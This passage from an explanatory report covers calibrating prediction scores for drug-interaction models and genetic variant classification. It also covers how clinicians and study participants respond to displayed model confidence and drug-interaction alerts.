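where TP is the number of justified actions, FP the number of needless ones and N the number of cases. The factor t/(1 − t) is the ratio of the two harms, S/M. At a threshold of 10 percent, a needless action cancels one ninth of a justified one, so up to nine needless treatments are acceptable for each necessary one. At 90 percent, a needless action cancels nine justified ones.

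Acting on no patients has a net benefit of 0. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its net benefit is higher than 0 and higher than the net benefit of acting on every patient.

The overestimating model from the calibration tables scored 5,000 pairs, and its predicted odds were ten times too high. To show the harm from this miscalibration, the table compares the model's raw scores with the same scores after perfect recalibration.

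| Threshold | Raw scores | Recalibrated scores | Act on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.241 | 0.263 | 0.219 |
| 50% | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.406 |
| 90% | −0.836 | 0.016 | −6.030 |

The two versions rank the pairs identically, so they have the same AUC. At a threshold of 10 percent, the raw scores lead to 2,000 extra switches but catch 102 more interactions, so the result is only slightly worse. At 90 percent, they lead to 618 needless switches, each of which counts as much as nine caught interactions, and the hospital would do better without the model. Recalibration makes the model safe at that threshold but barely useful, because only 91 percent of the pairs in even its top group interact.

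Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found the same effect in their data on ovarian tumours. Balancing the training data left the AUC at about 0.8, but the net benefit was negative at thresholds of 30 percent and above because balancing inflated the predicted risks. About 19 percent of the training tumours were malignant, so by the prior-shift formula, balancing multiplied the odds by about 4.2. A doctor who meant to refer women with a cancer risk of at least 30 percent would have referred women with a risk of about 9 percent.

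The TRIPOD guideline on how to report clinical prediction models recommends net benefit, according to the same paper.

### When ranking is enough

Some users need only a correct ranking, not calibrated probabilities. If a laboratory can afford 300 assays, every assay costs the same and every confirmed interaction is equally valuable, then testing the 300 highest-scoring pairs gives the most expected discoveries, provided the scores rank the pairs correctly by their probability of interacting. The laboratory would test the same pairs whether a score of 0.99 meant a 99 percent or a 9 percent chance of interaction.

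This argument fails when the laboratory must decide how many pairs to test. If a confirmed interaction is worth 20 times the cost of an assay, testing a pair is worthwhile as long as its probability of interacting is at least 5 percent. With balanced training data and a prevalence of 1 percent, that probability corresponds to a score of 0.84. A laboratory that treated the scores as probabilities would keep testing down to a score of 0.05, where it would need about 1,900 assays to find one interaction.

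Uncalibrated scores can also put interactions in the wrong order when some matter more than others. Suppose one pair scores 0.90, and another scores 0.30 but would be five times as dangerous. If the scores are calibrated, the second pair should go first, because its expected harm is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5, compared with 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 for the first. If the scores overstate the odds tenfold, the true probabilities are about 0.47 and 0.041. The expected harms are then 0.47 and 0.21, so the order reverses.

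Miscalibration can distort the ranking of pairs when it affects some pairs more than others. In the earlier example of 100 pairs scored at 0.99, 95 percent of the pairs of familiar drugs interacted, but only 33 percent of the pairs with a new drug did. A laboratory that could run only 60 assays should have tested the familiar pairs first, but it couldn't have learned this from the scores, which were the same for every pair.

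The ranking argument never applies to the pharmacist, who is considering one patient and one pair of drugs. The pharmacist can know that the pair ranks near the top of 1.8 million without knowing whether the probability is above 10 percent or above 90 percent.

### Calibrated evidence in clinical genetics

Clinical genetics has an established way of turning computer scores into probabilities for decisions. When a test finds an unusual variant in a patient's DNA, the laboratory classifies it as pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. In 2015, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published joint guidelines that grade each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, and list the combinations that justify each class.

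In *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018) found that 16 of the guidelines' 18 combinations of evidence fit Bayes' rule, although the committee that wrote the guidelines did not consider it. Their model gives each variant a 10 percent prior probability of being pathogenic, then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio for each level of evidence strength is the square of the ratio for the next weaker level.

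| Strength of evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability after one such piece |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 19% |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 350 | 97% |

"Likely pathogenic" means a probability above 90 percent, and "pathogenic" means one above 99 percent. From a prior of 10 percent, reaching these thresholds requires combined likelihood ratios of 81 and 891. One very strong and one moderate piece of evidence have a combined likelihood ratio of 350 × 4.33, or about 1,500, which gives a probability of 99.4 percent. Two strong pieces give 97 percent, which is only likely pathogenic by this calculation, although the guidelines called that combination pathogenic.

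The 10 percent comes from practice, where a laboratory testing a panel of relevant genes might find about ten variants in a patient, of which perhaps one causes the disease. It is also close to the measured share of disease-causing variants among the main kinds of uncertain variant in the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2.

On this scale, a score of 0.99 for drugs A and B from a perfectly trained model with balanced data would be strong evidence, because its likelihood ratio is 99. If the prior probability were 10 percent, raising it to 99 percent would also require independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9.

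### Calibrating the prediction tools

The 2015 guidelines counted computer predictions only as supporting evidence, and only if all the tools a laboratory consulted agreed. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) replaced this rule with measured strengths of evidence for 13 tools. The tools score missense variants, which change one building block of a protein.

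The team collected 11,834 classified variants from the public database ClinVar, leaving out those they knew the tools had trained on. For each possible score, they compared the numbers of pathogenic and benign variants with similar scores. Pathogenic variants are far more common in ClinVar than in the population, so they reweighted these counts to match an estimated 4.41 percent prior probability of pathogenicity. A score qualified for a grade only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on the likelihood ratio was high enough at that score and at every higher one.

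The results for REVEL, which combines the predictions of several other tools, show how little its raw scores resemble probabilities:

| REVEL score | Strength of evidence | Minimum probability for that grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.644 to 0.773 | Supporting | 10% |
| 0.773 to 0.932 | Moderate | 21% |
| 0.932 and above | Strong | 61% |

No tool reached the very strong grade for pathogenic variants, so none could classify a variant as pathogenic by itself. On 9,114 variants added to ClinVar later, the tools still met nearly all of their pathogenic grades, though PhyloP fell slightly short of the moderate grade.

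The team also tested the developers' recommended cutoffs for three popular tools, SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD. None reached even the supporting level of evidence, and CADD's cutoff for harmful variants fell in a range that indicates a benign variant. At these cutoffs, SIFT flagged 50 percent of rare variants in the general population as damaging, PolyPhen-2 flagged 29 percent and CADD flagged 65 percent, although only an estimated 4.41 percent of variants were pathogenic. Pejaver and colleagues point out that several prediction tools were designed mainly to find candidates for experiments. A good ranking may have been enough for that purpose.

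Some geneticists worried that the new grades would produce too much strong evidence. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases and found a median of one variant per person with strong computational evidence of harm. The effect on diagnoses has also been modest. *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations* (Dubé, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied calibrated cutoffs for eight tools to variants that a hospital laboratory had reported. A median of 5 percent of the uncertain variants changed class, and none became "pathogenic".

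### Disputes over the prior and the data

A fixed prior is convenient but can be badly wrong for a particular patient or gene. According to *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, up to 25 percent of the rare variants found in a patient who already has the symptoms of a specific inherited disease may be pathogenic, compared with at most about 1.5 percent of missense variants in an apparently healthy person. The next table shows how evidence that is just enough for "pathogenic" at a prior of 10 percent would be classified at other priors.

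| Prior | Probability with a likelihood ratio of 891 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 4.41% | 98% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 25% | 99.7% |

At a prior of 1 percent, one in ten such variants would be harmless instead of one in a hundred. To compensate, the CAGI paper raises the likelihood ratio for very strong evidence from 351 to 8,511.

Priors also differ between genes. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, estimated priors for 648 genes that ranged from almost 0 to 32.2 percent. The median was 5 percent, and 115 genes were above 10 percent. The team then recalibrated three tools for individual genes. For MSH2, a cancer gene, gene-specific REVEL cutoffs gave evidence in the right direction for 93 percent of the known variants, compared with 53 percent for the general cutoffs.

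The improvement was less consistent across genes. Gene-specific calibration matched or beat the general version in 75 of 101 genes for REVEL, but for the tool AlphaMissense the advantage was not statistically significant. Only about 3 percent of disease genes have enough classified variants for this approach. For the others, Chen and colleagues pooled parts of proteins in which a tool's scores had similar distributions. A team working on drug interactions would face the same trade-off, because more specific priors leave less data to estimate each one.

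The fixed 10 percent prior is still in use. Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker, in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*, converted the likelihood ratios into points that laboratories can add up, and acknowledged that this limits the system to a narrow range of priors. In 2025, *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* used the 10 percent prior to calibrate a new model and two existing ones, AlphaMissense and ESM1b. *OtoVCE*, a 2026 system for inherited hearing loss, also starts from 10 percent and adds evidence from a language model.

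Calibration is also circular if a tool trained on the variants used to calibrate it, which makes its scores look more reliable than they are. Pejaver and colleagues removed such variants where they could, but not every developer's training set was available. Removing them also does not help if a laboratory relied on a tool's score when it classified a variant for ClinVar, because the label then partly depends on that score. The team therefore wants ClinVar to record which version of a tool a laboratory used and what score it gave. Chen's comparisons have the same weakness because they also use ClinVar's labels.

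The same evidence can also be counted twice. The Bayesian calculation multiplies likelihood ratios as if each piece of evidence were independent. But a tool may give a variant a high score because the variant lies in a critical part of a protein, and that location already counts as evidence under the guidelines. Pejaver and colleagues cap the combined weight of those two pieces at "strong". They also tell laboratories to choose one tool before seeing any scores, because picking the most extreme of several scores would exaggerate the evidence.

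The same precautions would apply when combining a drug-pair score from a network trained on DrugBank with a warning from a reference work that DrugBank uses as a source. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would count some studies twice.

### How people respond to displayed confidence

A calibrated probability helps only if the person reading it responds sensibly. The most detailed experiment on this question, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), tested 272 American adults recruited online rather than clinicians. Participants judged from a table of facts whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each judged 40 people and learned after each answer whether it was right. Four of the five groups had help from a model that was right 80 percent of the time.

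The table gives each group's accuracy. The last two columns show the odds that participants followed the model when it was wrong, relative to those who saw only its prediction.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Model wrong, high confidence | Model wrong, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
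| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Telling people that the model was 80 percent accurate made no significant difference to the quality of their decisions. Showing them its confidence in each case, or its accuracy on similar people, significantly improved their decisions. The groups shown either of these also did slightly better than the model would have done alone.

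Both kinds of information made people more likely to follow the model when it was wrong with high confidence, and less likely to follow it when it was wrong with low confidence. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the model's errors had misleadingly high confidence scores. Participants took the score seriously whether or not it was accurate, which is a good reason to calibrate a score before displaying it.

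*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by several of the same researchers, applies the experiment to physicians. It recommends showing a system's performance on similar past cases, which it calls especially valuable when the system is wrong but confident. The original results only partly support that advice. When the model was wrong but confident, people who saw its performance on similar cases followed it more often than people who saw only its prediction. They followed it less often than people who saw its confidence, but that difference was not significant, and the confidence group had the highest accuracy overall.

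For drugs A and B, a similar-case figure might be "of 200 past pairs like this one, 140 interacted". This would be easier to understand than a score of 0.99, but it would still have to be based on the right population and the right definition of an interaction.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern with medical images. Participants judged 15 cases as cancer or benign, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer and confidence. Their accuracy rose in all 12 cases where the model was right and fell in all three where it was wrong. In one of those three, the model was 94 percent confident that a cancer was benign, and participants' accuracy dropped from 86 to 46 percent. Their average accuracy across all cases still rose from 53 to 67 percent, but the model's own accuracy was 80 percent.

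People can also rely on a model too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the model had been right about 76 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent without the model and only 49.8 percent with its answers. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further. As in Behzad's experiment, people could not tell from an overall accuracy figure when to follow the model.

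Training and experience do not remove the problem. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes experiments in which misleading predictions about whether patients were emergencies led nurses to misjudge routine cases that they handled easily on their own. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a warning from a study's lead author, Orson Xu, that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner. A hospital should therefore test a display with the people who will use it, and include cases in which the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction.

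### Drug-interaction alerts

Many hospitals already warn prescribers about drug interactions, but prescribers dismiss most of the warnings. Riyazat and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies that put the override rate at 90 percent. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports rates from 56.3 to 95.6 percent for drug-interaction alerts. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent, so the override rate alone doesn't show how often prescribers are right to dismiss a warning.

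Prescribers who override an alert may still act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, where physicians overrode 92.2 percent. The most common reasons were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33 percent) or adjust the dose (27 percent). If they did so, many of the alerts recorded as overridden worked.

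Restricting alerts to the most serious interactions does not necessarily help. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counted 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021, and prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides saw a need for a recommendation in only 3.2 percent. The system raised false alarms because it looked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period and ignored patient data such as heart-rhythm measurements. The combination of a newer blood thinner and a type of heparin caused half of the alerts.

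Riyazat and colleagues blame the content of the alerts, because a warning without a mechanism or evidence gives a doctor nothing to act on. Based on the hospital's figures, missing information about the patient seems the more likely cause. A model given only the two molecules could be perfectly calibrated over all patients and still produce this kind of false alarm.

A high rate of false alarms can be justified. If the alert threshold is 10 percent, a drug pair with a 20 percent chance of interacting warrants an alert, even though four in five such alerts will be needless. But each alert takes attention, and prescribers who see too many may stop reading them.

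The threshold formula can include both effects. Let a be the harm of the interruption and f the share of alerts that prescribers follow, and assume that they follow true and false alerts equally often. If a needless switch has a harm of 1 and a missed interaction a harm of 9, an alert is worthwhile when

p > (a + f) / (10f)

When a is 0.1, the threshold is 11 percent if prescribers follow every alert and 20 percent if they follow one in ten. A hospital where prescribers override most alerts should therefore show fewer, and it needs calibrated probabilities to choose which to drop.

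Prescribers may also pay more attention to alerts when there are fewer of them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, which had screened out unimportant alerts. Prescribers accepted 40 percent of 24,849 alerts, a far higher share than at the other two hospitals, though the settings differ in many ways. Reviewers still judged about a third of 496 sampled overrides inappropriate. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Some of the drug combinations they let through put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage.
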